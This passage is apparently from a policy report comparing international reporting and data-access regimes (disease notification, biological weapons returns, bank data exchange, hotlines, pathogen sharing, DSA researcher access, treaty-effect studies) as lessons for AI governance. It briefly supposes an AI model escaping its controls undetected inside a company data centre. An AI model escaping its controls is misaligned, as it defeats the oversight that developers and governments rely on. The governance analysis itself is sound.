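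The revised International Health Regulations, adopted in 2005 and in force since 2007, bind 196 countries. They replace the short list with four criteria: the event has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, and there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event meets at least two of these criteria. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require notification.

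The notification period therefore starts only when national officials have assessed the event. The Regulations give them 48 hours to do this after they receive a report. A local official who withholds a report can delay notification without the national government missing a deadline.

The more important change was to let the WHO act on unofficial reports. It scans news sites, medical mailing lists and other sources, and can ask a government to verify what it finds. The government must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is serious, the WHO can share what it knows with other countries. The WHO has said that more than 60% of its first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources.

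Outsiders were finding outbreaks faster even before these rules took effect. Chan and colleagues (2010), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection*, studied outbreaks that the WHO verified between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days to about 14. Most of those years came before 2007, so the spread of the internet probably explains the drop better than the new duty does.

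The outbreak in Wuhan severely tested the system. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's China office noticed a statement on the city health commission's website about a cluster of pneumonia cases, and a medical mailing list carried a similar report. The WHO asked China for verification on 1 January. Chinese officials replied on 3 January with information on 44 patients, at least a day later than the rules allow.

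Later delays were longer. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by the first days of January, but no sequence was public until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released one without official approval. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed these events for the WHO's members in 2021, thought the WHO could have declared it eight days earlier. The panel also criticised the many governments that did little in February after the warning.

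Notification was therefore incomplete and late by days and weeks, but it did happen. The unofficial sources probably helped bring it about, because Beijing could no longer keep the cluster secret once the Wuhan notice was circulating abroad. They were less useful for learning how the disease spread, since the best evidence was in Chinese hospitals.

Honest reporting can hurt the country that does it. In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and their government told the WHO at once. Within days, Britain, the EU and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at sequencing. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken before the announcement, so the bans had targeted the country that looked hardest for the variant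 when it was already in the Netherlands too.

The International Health Regulations try to discourage travel restrictions that go beyond the WHO's advice. A country whose restrictions significantly interfere with travel must explain its scientific reasons within 48 hours. The WHO can ask it to reconsider but can't force it to. A health minister deciding whether to report an outbreak is therefore likely to face a larger and more certain penalty for reporting than for waiting.

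Many governments also lack the means to comply. Gostin and Katz (2016) report in *The International Health Regulations* that by 2014, two years after the original deadline, only 64 countries had told the WHO they had the laboratories, surveillance and staff the Regulations require. About 80 had asked for more time, and most of the rest had not replied.

In June 2024 the members agreed on amendments. They created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", required each country to name a national authority to carry out the Regulations, and set up a committee to help with compliance. The committee's terms describe it as non-punitive. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for the countries that had not rejected them. The United States had done so that July, and left the WHO itself in January 2026. The amendments do not compensate a country that reports early and loses its tourists,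 so they mainly address shortages of staff and money and leave the reasons for silence much as they were. (The sharing of virus samples is the subject of a separate agreement.)

### Yearly returns on biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Instead, its members agreed in 1986 to send each other annual reports, with the first due in 1987. Each state lists its high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws and vaccine factories, and says whether it has ever had a biological weapons programme. These "confidence-building measures" are a political commitment and do not appear in the treaty.

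Fewer than a fifth of members filed in the first year. By around 2010 roughly 70 did, or about two in five, and in the early 2020s the share rose to a little over half. After more than three decades, nearly half of the members still do not file, even though the form imposes no limits and requires no visits.

Counting the states that file returns also overstates compliance. A state can tick a box to say that it has nothing to declare or nothing new, and some returns contain little else. The UN circulates returns without translating them, and many members let only other governments read theirs. Nobody is responsible for checking whether the returns are accurate.

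The Soviet Union filed returns under the Biological Weapons Convention in the late 1980s while it ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors, not the Convention's procedures, exposed the programme. A simple count of returns would have ranked the Soviet Union above the dozens of countries that had no such programme but filed nothing.

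Officials who try to get more states to file returns mostly blame low participation on a lack of capacity. A complete return needs information from the ministries of health, agriculture, defence and science, and a small country with no biotechnology industry may see little point in collecting it. Participation is lowest in Africa and among small island states and high in Europe, and filings rose after members created a small support unit in 2006 to send reminders and help with the forms. Both patterns support the capacity explanation and are what the managerial school would predict.

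But a reminder would not have made the Soviet return honest. Chayes and Chayes' remedies suit missing forms, but governments also need a way to detect false ones. They discussed inspections in the 1990s and failed to agree. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected the proposed method because of concerns about companies' proprietary information. AI developers share those concerns.

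### Bank accounts

In 2005, the German tax office had little chance of finding money that a German had hidden in a Swiss bank. It could ask Switzerland for help only in narrow circumstances, and it had to know whom to ask about.

Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, tax authorities send each other bank account information without waiting for a request. Each bank finds out where its customers are resident for tax. Once a year it reports the name, tax number, balance and income of every foreign resident to its own tax authority, which forwards the records to the customer's home country. The German tax office, for example, can then compare what a Swiss bank reported about a German resident with what that person declared.

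About 50 countries and territories first exchanged information on financial accounts in 2017, and about as many, including Switzerland, joined in 2018. More than 100 now take part. In 2022 the exchanges covered over 123 million accounts holding almost €12 trillion, according to the OECD's Global Forum on tax transparency.

Political pressure, rather than a well-designed form, led states to give up banking secrecy. In 2009 the G20 threatened uncooperative tax havens with sanctions, and the OECD published a list. The four countries in its worst category promised to cooperate and left that category within a week. The resulting agreements had little effect, because a haven needed only twelve to count as cooperative, and some signed several of theirs with other havens. The agreements also required havens to provide information only in response to specific requests.

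The United States went much further with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010, which required foreign banks to report their American customers. A bank that refused would lose 30% of certain payments it received from the United States. No large international bank could accept that, so governments changed their secrecy laws to let banks comply. Once banks had built systems to identify Americans, identifying customers from other countries cost much less, and European governments pushed for a common standard.

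Getting countries to comply takes more routine pressure. The Global Forum's members review each other's laws, then check whether banks collect the data in practice and authorities send it in usable form, and the reports are public. A poor result can help put a country on the EU's list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions, which exposes it to extra taxes and checks on business with EU members. A country also receives no data from others until it can keep that data confidential, though this matters little to a tax haven with no income tax.

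The effect on deposits is unusually well measured. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) compared deposits in tax havens before and after the rules and estimated that the rules reduced foreigners' deposits there by 11.5%. An OECD working paper (O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer, 2019) linked automatic exchange to a decline of about 22%. The two studies used different countries, dates and methods, but both suggest that behaviour changed. Tax evasion may have fallen less than deposits did, because some of the money may have moved into property or companies that the rules did not cover.

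Some of the money also moved to the United States, which never adopted the standard. Casi and colleagues found that deposits there increased. The US government sends partner governments some data under its own agreements, but less than it receives. The United States is therefore the largest gap in a system that its own threat made possible, and no other government has been able to threaten it with anything comparable.

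### Telephone lines between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed on a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and on a Defense Telephone Link in 2008, but neither country promised to answer calls on them.

In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. Both times American officials called on the hotline and nobody answered, according to Elmgren and Koh. The defence line went unused when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and again when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in 2023. China had not formally suspended the line either time, but it cancelled several related military talks after Pelosi's visit. Even when relations are good, setting up a call on the line requires 48 hours' notice.

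The equipment worked and staff were available when these calls went unanswered. A Chinese leader may want time to decide on a position before speaking, and refusing a call is an easy way to show anger. American officials tend to see a hotline as a safety device that should work regardless of politics, while Beijing has treated contact as a reward for good behavior.

Partly because of this history, Elmgren and Koh want the AI incident channel to have civilian hosts and be used routinely. Their model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in the 1980s. The State Department hosts the American center, which has a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. Its staff work around the clock and have mostly handled routine notices about missiles and inspections.

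Russia's suspension of the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 gives some support to the argument for routine use. Russia stopped most of the treaty's data exchanges but said it would keep sending notices of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. These notices, which help both sides avoid mistaking a test for an attack, are simpler and less intrusive than the exchanges that stopped.

The case for civilian hosts is weaker, because China has shown that it will cut civilian contacts too. In August 2022 it announced eight measures in response to Pelosi's visit. Three cancelled military talks, and the other five suspended civilian cooperation on climate change, drugs, crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. Elmgren and Koh accept that no US–China channel is immune to political shocks. Civilian hosts may still bring better technical knowledge, which is a good enough reason to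 prefer them.

### When governments report

The sharing game suggested that governments would report more when others could discover a concealed incident and when concealment harmed their own interests. The table compares the five histories with that prediction.

| Arrangement | Can others find out independently? | What silence costs | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Yes, if the release is large | Embarrassment | Chernobyl admitted after detection abroad; 2017 release never admitted |
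| Disease outbreaks | Often, but with less detail | Little, while honesty can bring travel bans | Late and partial in 2020, prompt from South Africa in 2021 |
| Biological returns | Rarely | Almost nothing | About half file, and some returns have been false |
| Bank accounts | Only through leaks and informers | Listing, and formerly the threat to banks' US income | More than 100 exchange data every year |
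| US–China hotlines | At once, since nobody answers | Little | Repeated silence in crises |

Comparing biological returns with bank account reporting best supports the idea that penalties increase reporting. Outsiders cannot easily see inside either a laboratory or a bank, yet countries report far more fully on bank accounts, where they face penalties for withholding information. The comparison is imperfect because a tax authority forwards routine records about other people's money, while a biological weapons programme is the state's own secret. Still, Swiss governments had defended banking secrecy for generations, and they gave it up within a few years of the American threat.

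Chernobyl also fits the pattern, because the Soviet Union disclosed the accident on the day Sweden raised the alarm. China's disclosures in early 2020 roughly fit too, since it confirmed what was already public before it disclosed what only its own doctors knew. South Africa's report of a new variant may not be an exception, even though silence would have done the country less harm. Laboratories in other countries were sequencing the same virus and would probably have found the variant within days, and South African scientists had strong professional reasons to publish.

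The ruthenium-106 case fits the sharing game worst. In that game, a government caught concealing an incident loses the other side's future warnings. Detection was about as good as it can be. Dozens of stations recorded the cloud, several institutes traced it to the same region, and Russia's own weather service confirmed high readings near the plant. But no European government would have punished Russia by withholding a radiation alert, since alerts protect innocent people on both sides of a border. Russia therefore risked only bad publicity if it was caught, and Rosatom, which had reactors to sell abroad, may have judged an admission worse. The European Parliament (2017) question cited those sales as a reason for concern, and they were also the only area where European governments had some leverage.

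The hotlines show the same thing in a different way. Washington knew immediately that Beijing was not answering, and the knowledge was useless.

An AI incident may be harder to detect than a nuclear release. If an agent breaks into a foreign network, the victim may notice, but a model that escapes its controls inside a company's own data centre releases no radiation for other countries to detect, as Sweden did after Chernobyl. A detailed warning about an AI incident would also reveal more than a radiation warning does. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports a finding by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding that sharing complex nuclear safety technology required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A notice that radiation is on its way requires much less trust, but no such notice came in 2017.

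## Access to samples, data and platforms for research

Laboratories need a sample of a new influenza virus, or at least its genetic sequence, to make a vaccine against it. The country where people are falling ill usually controls both. If it shares neither, other countries cannot make a vaccine, even if it reported the virus within hours.

### Indonesia's bird flu samples

For decades, countries sent influenza samples to a laboratory network run by the WHO and asked for nothing in return. Indonesia, which had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, had stopped sending them by early 2007. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia would have had to buy that vaccine at the market price, probably after richer countries had placed their orders.

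Withholding the samples was dangerous for everyone, Indonesians included, because without them foreign laboratories couldn't tell whether the virus was adapting to spread between people. But it gave Indonesia bargaining power that years of complaints had not. After four years of negotiation, the WHO's members unanimously adopted a new arrangement, the *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework*, in May 2011.

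The Framework relies on two standard contracts. One covers exchanges among the more than 150 laboratories in the network. The other covers viruses sent to vaccine makers and others outside it. A vaccine maker has to choose at least two commitments from a list that includes donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it is produced, reserving at least 10% at an affordable price, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in poorer countries. A company that made 200 million doses might therefore have to donate 20 million and reserve another 20 million at an affordable price.

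Companies that use the network also pay the WHO a combined $28 million a year, according to the WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*. Full payment every year from 2012 to 2025 would total about $390 million. Anne Huvos, who heads the Framework's secretariat, writes in *Message From the Head of the Pip Framework Secretariat* that the money has supported laboratories, regulators and pandemic planning in 86 countries. The number of countries supported doesn't measure how much better prepared they are.

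The Framework itself is soft law, but the contracts under it bind the companies that sign them. This let governments avoid a treaty while giving the WHO promises it could take to arbitration. The vaccine promises are untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. The contracts also apply only to physical samples of viruses with pandemic potential. A company that designs its vaccine from a downloaded sequence may never need a sample, in which case it owes nothing.

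### The pathogen annex

Without such a bargain for COVID-19, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement that would extend the bargain to other diseases. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO 20% of their production, at least half of it as a donation. The members left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which was due in May 2026.

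They missed that date. According to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), richer countries mostly want a database that scientists anywhere can use quickly. Many poorer countries want a guarantee that they will get the resulting drugs and vaccines, and some would close the database to anyone who hasn't registered and signed a contract with the WHO. The drug industry points out that early publication of the coronavirus genome helped scientists develop vaccines fast. Registration would take some time, but if downloads are anonymous, the WHO will not know whom to ask for vaccines.

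In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part, what a country must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen, and whether to leave out influenza (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Another two weeks of talks ended in November with a renewed promise to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Countries can't start ratifying the Pandemic Agreement until they adopt the PABS annex (Hindustan Times, *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*), so this dispute has held up the rest of the agreement.

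Indonesia had a virus that others badly wanted at the time, whereas the Geneva negotiators are bargaining over an undiscovered virus, and nobody knows which country will have it.

### Two ways to share genomes

In February 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories would put any assembled human DNA sequence longer than 1,000 letters online within 24 hours, without seeking a patent on it. Scientists normally kept their data private until they had published a paper. Under the agreement, known as the Bermuda Principles, a rival could analyse a laboratory's data and publish first.

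The laboratories accepted daily release mainly because their funders required it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, funded about 90% of the project's human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018). Both wrote daily release into their policies, and anyone could check the public database to see whether a laboratory had released its data. Germany, France and Japan had rules on publicly funded data that conflicted with daily release, and they had to make exceptions to stay in the project. Daily release also helped the laboratories check one another's work and avoid sequencing the same stretch twice.

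The funders had no such leverage over Celera, a company that used its own money to begin a rival human genome project in 1998. Celera used the public data but restricted access to its own. Research funders also lack this leverage over frontier AI developers, which don't depend on research grants.

Influenza researchers had no dominant funder either, and many were reluctant to put sequences in an open database, where strangers could use their work without crediting them. GISAID, a database that opened in 2008, let them keep some control. Its users register under their own names and agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, to try to collaborate with them and not to pass the data on. Countries that had been wary of open databases, including Indonesia and China, contributed. By early 2023 GISAID held more than 15 million coronavirus genomes. Its terms can't explain that whole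 total, because the pandemic would have brought many genomes to almost any database, but many laboratories chose GISAID over an open one.

GISAID's control over users also let it shut them out. In March 2023 an international group found sequences in the database from the Wuhan market that had been linked to many of the first COVID-19 cases. Some of the samples contained DNA from raccoon dogs, which can carry the virus. After the group published its analysis, GISAID suspended its members' access and accused them of breaking its terms by publishing before the Chinese scientists who had supplied the data. The group denied this. *Science* magazine investigated GISAID that spring and described other researchers who had lost access or feared losing it. The magazine also had difficulty establishing who was really in charge of the database.

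Contributors need some protection against being scooped, and GISAID's rules provide it. The problem was that the same organisation enforced the rules and heard complaints about them.

### Clinical trials and the fines nobody paid

American law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post a summary of the results on a public website, normally within a year of collecting the main data. Doctors and patients can then learn about failed trials as well as successful ones. Since 2007 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to seek fines of $10,000 a day or more from sponsors that don't comply, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) can withhold grants.

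*Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) examined 13,327 trials that had ended between 2008 and 2012 and were probably covered by the law. Sponsors had reported results on time for 13% of these trials, and on time or late for 38%. Companies reported on time for 17% of their trials, compared with 8% for trials funded by the NIH.

A clearer rule took effect in January 2017. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) audited 4,209 trials whose results were due between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of the trials, and for 64% when late reports were included. The FDA had still not fined anyone, and compliance had stopped improving in the middle of 2018.

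Reporting had therefore increased a good deal without any fines, although the two audits covered different sets of trials. The clearer rule probably helped, as did a public website where Goldacre's team named late sponsors. Sponsors that ran many trials did far better than those that ran few. This suggests that having staff who know the procedure matters a lot, which supports the managerial school.

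But more than a third of the results were still missing. The FDA's letters are the best evidence that a threat would help. Most sponsors that received a preliminary warning then submitted their results. In 2021 the agency sent its first formal notice, to the drug company Acceleron, which complied soon afterwards. Sponsors seem to have worried less about a fine that in theory applied to thousands of them than about a letter addressed to them. By 2024 the FDA had still not fined any sponsor.

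### Facebook's promised data

In 2018, academics wanted to study Facebook's influence on elections, but the company had no legal duty to help them. It had also just been through a scandal in which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of tens of millions of users through an academic's app. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford proposed Social Science One, a way to share data more safely.

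The design dealt with most of the obvious conflicts of interest. A small commission of academics would sign confidentiality agreements and learn what data Facebook held. Other academics would review research proposals, charitable foundations would pay for the work, and Facebook would not be able to veto what researchers published.

Facebook was supposed to supply the main dataset within months but repeatedly delayed it because of privacy concerns. In 2019 the foundations gave the company a deadline and then began to withdraw. Facebook released the data in February 2020. They covered about 38 million web links that people had shared, with random noise added to the figures to protect users' privacy.

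In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data had left out about half of its American users, those who had shown too little interest in politics for it to guess their views. An Italian researcher had noticed that the numbers didn't match a report the company had published. Leaving out this group is especially damaging to a study of political polarisation. Facebook called the omission a technical error, and there is no good evidence otherwise. Some researchers had already spent more than a year on the data.

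The commission could choose good researchers, but it couldn't make Facebook deliver data on time or verify the data it received. Platforms have withdrawn other voluntary access altogether. X, formerly Twitter, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

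### A legal right to platform data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so that they can study "systemic risks" such as threats to elections, fundamental rights or children. Researchers apply to the platform for public data, such as posts and like counts, but need a regulator's approval for internal data, such as who saw a post or the results of the platform's own experiments. According to Alliancy's *l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*, platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data so that researchers know what data exist.

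The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve a researcher's application for data. For most platforms that is Ireland's media regulator, even if the researcher applies through a regulator at home. Applicants must work for a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and show that they need it. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can then ask for changes, for instance to protect trade secrets, and the dispute may go to mediation, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*.

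This route to internal data opened in October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had not approved any by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (2026), Bruns's notes on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller.

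Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied on the first day for data on paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. After about 80 working days, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven points, they report in *If at first you don't succeed*. They hadn't proved that they worked at their universities, because their documents were in the wrong language. They take much of the blame and advise other researchers to involve their university's lawyers and its data protection and security staff from the start. This is a nuisance for a large Dutch university, but a small university may not have such staff.

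X has rejected about three quarters of researchers' applications for access to public data, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for making this data too hard to obtain. X then promised to provide free access, vet applications faster and let eligible researchers collect public data automatically, which its contract terms had banned. The Commission accepted this plan in July 2026, although the board of national regulators had judged it insufficient (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

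Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, suspects that X may mainly have wanted to avoid daily penalties, and notes that a successful appeal in court could still weaken the researchers' rights. Even so, X has now promised, under threat of further penalties, to reopen the free access it closed in 2023, and Social Science One never had that kind of leverage.

The fine on X appears to be the only DSA fine so far that clearly concerns researchers. By December 2026 the Commission had also fined the online retailers Temu and AliExpress, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were giving researchers too little public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta has since made binding commitments in the same case, but those described in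 The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* cover reports of illegal content and users' appeals.

Article 40 will soon apply to an AI product. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties will cover ChatGPT's search function. Researchers might ask, for example, how often it sends voters to unreliable sources, but they are unlikely to get the model's weights.

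### Terms for research on AI models

The arrangements differ most in what the owner gets back and in who can say no.

| Arrangement | Who vets users | What the owner gets in return | Who pays | Who can refuse in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza framework | WHO and its laboratories | Vaccine promises and help with preparedness | Manufacturers | The country with the virus |
| Bermuda Principles | Nobody, the data are public | Grants | Research funders | Laboratories with other funding |
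| GISAID | GISAID | Credit and some control over use | Donors and host institutions | GISAID |
| US trial results | Nobody, the results are public | Nothing | Trial sponsors | Sponsors, since fines are so rare |
| Social Science One | Academics | Goodwill | Foundations | Facebook |
| DSA, internal data | National regulators | Nothing | Platforms and universities | The regulator, or a platform with accepted grounds |

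AI developers mostly choose for themselves which outsiders get special access to their models. An independent body could take over the vetting, with requirements that depend on the risk. Someone who only wants to test a public model for bias would need little more than registration and a promise that the company won't close their account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed such a promise in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, because the terms of service of many AI products forbid the attacks that safety researchers need to try. Access to training records, or to a model without its safeguards, would justify checks closer to the DSA's. With a standard application form and a chance to correct mistakes, researchers would not be rejected over the language of a document.

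In return, developers could get private notice of serious flaws and a fixed period to repair them before the researcher publishes. A standard contract would also save them from negotiating with every university separately.

Countries without frontier developers can also bargain for access. In the Network's joint tests, models handled some dangerous requests badly in Kiswahili, and a Kenyan team is well placed to find out why. Kenya's government could offer test results, expert graders and records of local incidents in exchange for access and computing time. It would do better to share only the test results and keep the questions, because a developer with the questions no longer needs the team. Kenya would have less leverage than Indonesia had in 2007, since a company can hire Kiswahili speakers or accept poor performance in the language. Several countries would have more leverage if they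 negotiated together with one standard contract.

Research access also needs funding, because permission to study a large model is of little use to a laboratory that can't afford the computers to run it. The influenza framework is the best precedent, because manufacturers pay a fixed total and the WHO decides how to spend it. Developers could similarly pay into a fund that buys computing time for researchers they didn't choose. Even several times the manufacturers' $28 million a year would be a small expense for the largest developers.

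Any developer will want to refuse some requests, and sometimes it should. The DSA's approach of allowing refusal only on a short list of grounds, and having someone else settle disputes, seems right. Given what happened with GISAID, the vetting body's decisions should also be open to appeal. None of this would help a foreign researcher if the developer's government forbade access, as the US government did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

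Researchers outside the EU can apply under Article 40, but they have to study risks within the EU. The Kenyan team could ask how ChatGPT's search function treats a German election, but it would have no right to ask about a Kenyan one. To study problems in Kenya, it can use models with published weights, which need no permission but are usually some months behind the best models. It could also apply for remote access to a closed model, through a computer that the developer or a government institute controls.

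A team with remote access would also need to know that it had the real model. The users missing from Facebook's data went unnoticed for a year and a half, until somebody compared two sets of numbers. The team could make a similar comparison by putting a random sample of its questions to the product that customers use and looking for differences the developer couldn't explain.

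## Statistical studies and field experiments on compliance

Comparing members of an agreement with non-members can overstate the agreement's effect. Suppose 50 of 100 governments voluntarily join an agreement to run offices that collect AI incident reports from companies. A year later, 45 members and 10 non-members have such an office, a gap of 35. If 42 of those members already had an office before joining, at most three opened one because of the agreement. If two of the non-members also opened theirs that year, a general trend may explain two of those three.

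Researchers estimate what members would have done without an agreement by comparing them with similar countries that did not join. They can match countries by income or form of government, but not by how much a minister cares about the subject, because nobody records that.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) compares the problem of measuring a treaty's effect on compliance to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy don't, comparing their health later reveals little about the drug's effect. With treaties the bias usually runs the other way, because the states most likely to sign are those already most inclined to comply.

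Comparing states that joined an agreement with states that did not can give a badly misleading picture of the agreement's effects. *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, 2016) used 94 statistical models from 16 studies to test whether membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor appeared to affect outcomes that have little or nothing to do with trade rules. Membership appeared to have a statistically significant effect on 34% of these outcomes, when chance alone should produce about 5% at the usual threshold. Membership of a treaty on trade in endangered species gave similarly high rates of false positives. Apparently, states that join an agreement differ from other states in so many ways that membership can seem to explain unrelated outcomes.

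### What 224 studies of treaties found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) made the broadest attempt to find out whether treaties work, in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that used statistics to evaluate a treaty among more than two countries. Only 82 of these reported enough detail for their results to be combined, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with one of the researchers. The 82 studies supplied 199 estimates.

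One study might measure trade in dollars and another torture on a five-point scale. To average such different outcomes, the researchers converted every estimate to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A z-statistic mainly measures how clearly an effect stands out from random variation, so even a tiny effect can have a high z-statistic if the study covers enough countries and years.

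Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, that treaties on trade and finance had, on average, their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect, and some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour.

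The researchers also found that, among treaties outside trade and finance, those with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no detectable difference in these treaties. The treaties also seemed to do worse when more countries had negotiated them, perhaps because each additional country wants something weakened.

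This is discouraging for lightweight AI instruments, which consist mostly of oversight and transparency. But the finding on enforcement, like the rest of this literature, is weakened by the lack of random assignment. Governments may accept a penalty clause mainly when they already intend to comply, in which case the clause would look effective even if nobody ever used it.

The synthesis appears to have no published rebuttal, but other research weakens parts of it. Hoffman and colleagues rated only two of the 82 studies as having a serious risk of bias, which looks generous in light of the false alarms that Chaudoin and colleagues found. Two of the largest beneficial effects outside economics came from the WTO's predecessor, which supposedly reduced child labour and made migration to new member countries easier. A selection effect could produce such results. The effect of trade agreements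 on trade itself is more credible, since the agreements were designed to increase it.

The unfavorable findings on the children's convention are also uncertain. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child deaths and vaccination, notes that findings on human rights treaties vary with the treaty and the method. An earlier analysis had linked ratification to slightly more measles vaccination. Almost every country has ratified this convention, so researchers have very few non-members to compare with members. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, describe a related problem that can make a treaty seem more effective than it is. If ratifications and respect for human rights both rise gradually over several decades, the shared trend can easily look like an effect in a statistical test.

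Averages can also hide successes. The Montreal Protocol has phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New paper explores major opportunities under the Montreal Protocol*. Some of that decline might have happened without the treaty, but the Protocol still shows that treaties can work. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties have either not worked or not received enough rigorous study, a more cautious claim than the one in their title.

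*Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, reports that studies measuring change from a treaty's signing found larger effects than those measuring it from ratification, and that those measuring it from entry into force found none. Hoffman thinks negotiation and signing change what governments regard as normal. That would favor soft law, which has no ratification or entry into force. But the larger effects may also arise because governments sign when they have already decided to change.

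Research on soft law is thinner. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, a study of the WHO's voluntary code on recruiting health workers from poorer countries, draws on interviews with informed people in four rich countries 11 months after the code's adoption and again after four years. Both times, most said the code had led to no significant change in policy. Interviews can miss gradual influence, but four years is a long time for a code to have so little noticeable effect on the people meant to apply it.

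### Whether an IMF promise changes behaviour

The best-known dispute about the selection effect concerns a promise that members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can make under Article VIII of its treaty. A government that accepts the article agrees not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, for instance by stopping an importer from buying dollars to pay a foreign supplier. The IMF doesn't directly reward governments for accepting or punish them for refusing, and a government can't formally withdraw its acceptance.

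Among up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997, governments that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for those that had not. Beth Simmons (2000) controlled for factors such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans, and still found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She attributed this to reputation, since a government loses more credibility with investors when it reverses its policy after making a public legal promise.

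Von Stein noticed that much of the change came too early to be an effect of signing. The share of future signatories with payment restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in the years before they signed. The IMF usually encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before urging them to sign. Future signatories had also been less likely to restrict payments than countries that never signed, even long before signing.

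She therefore built a model with three linked equations that predict which states sign, which signatories restrict payments, and which non-signatories do. The model allows unmeasured reasons for signing, such as a new finance minister's belief in open markets, to also influence restrictions. With this correction, signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 points in the first year after a government had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. She concluded that the article mostly worked as a screen, meaning that investors could trust signatories because becoming one was difficult.

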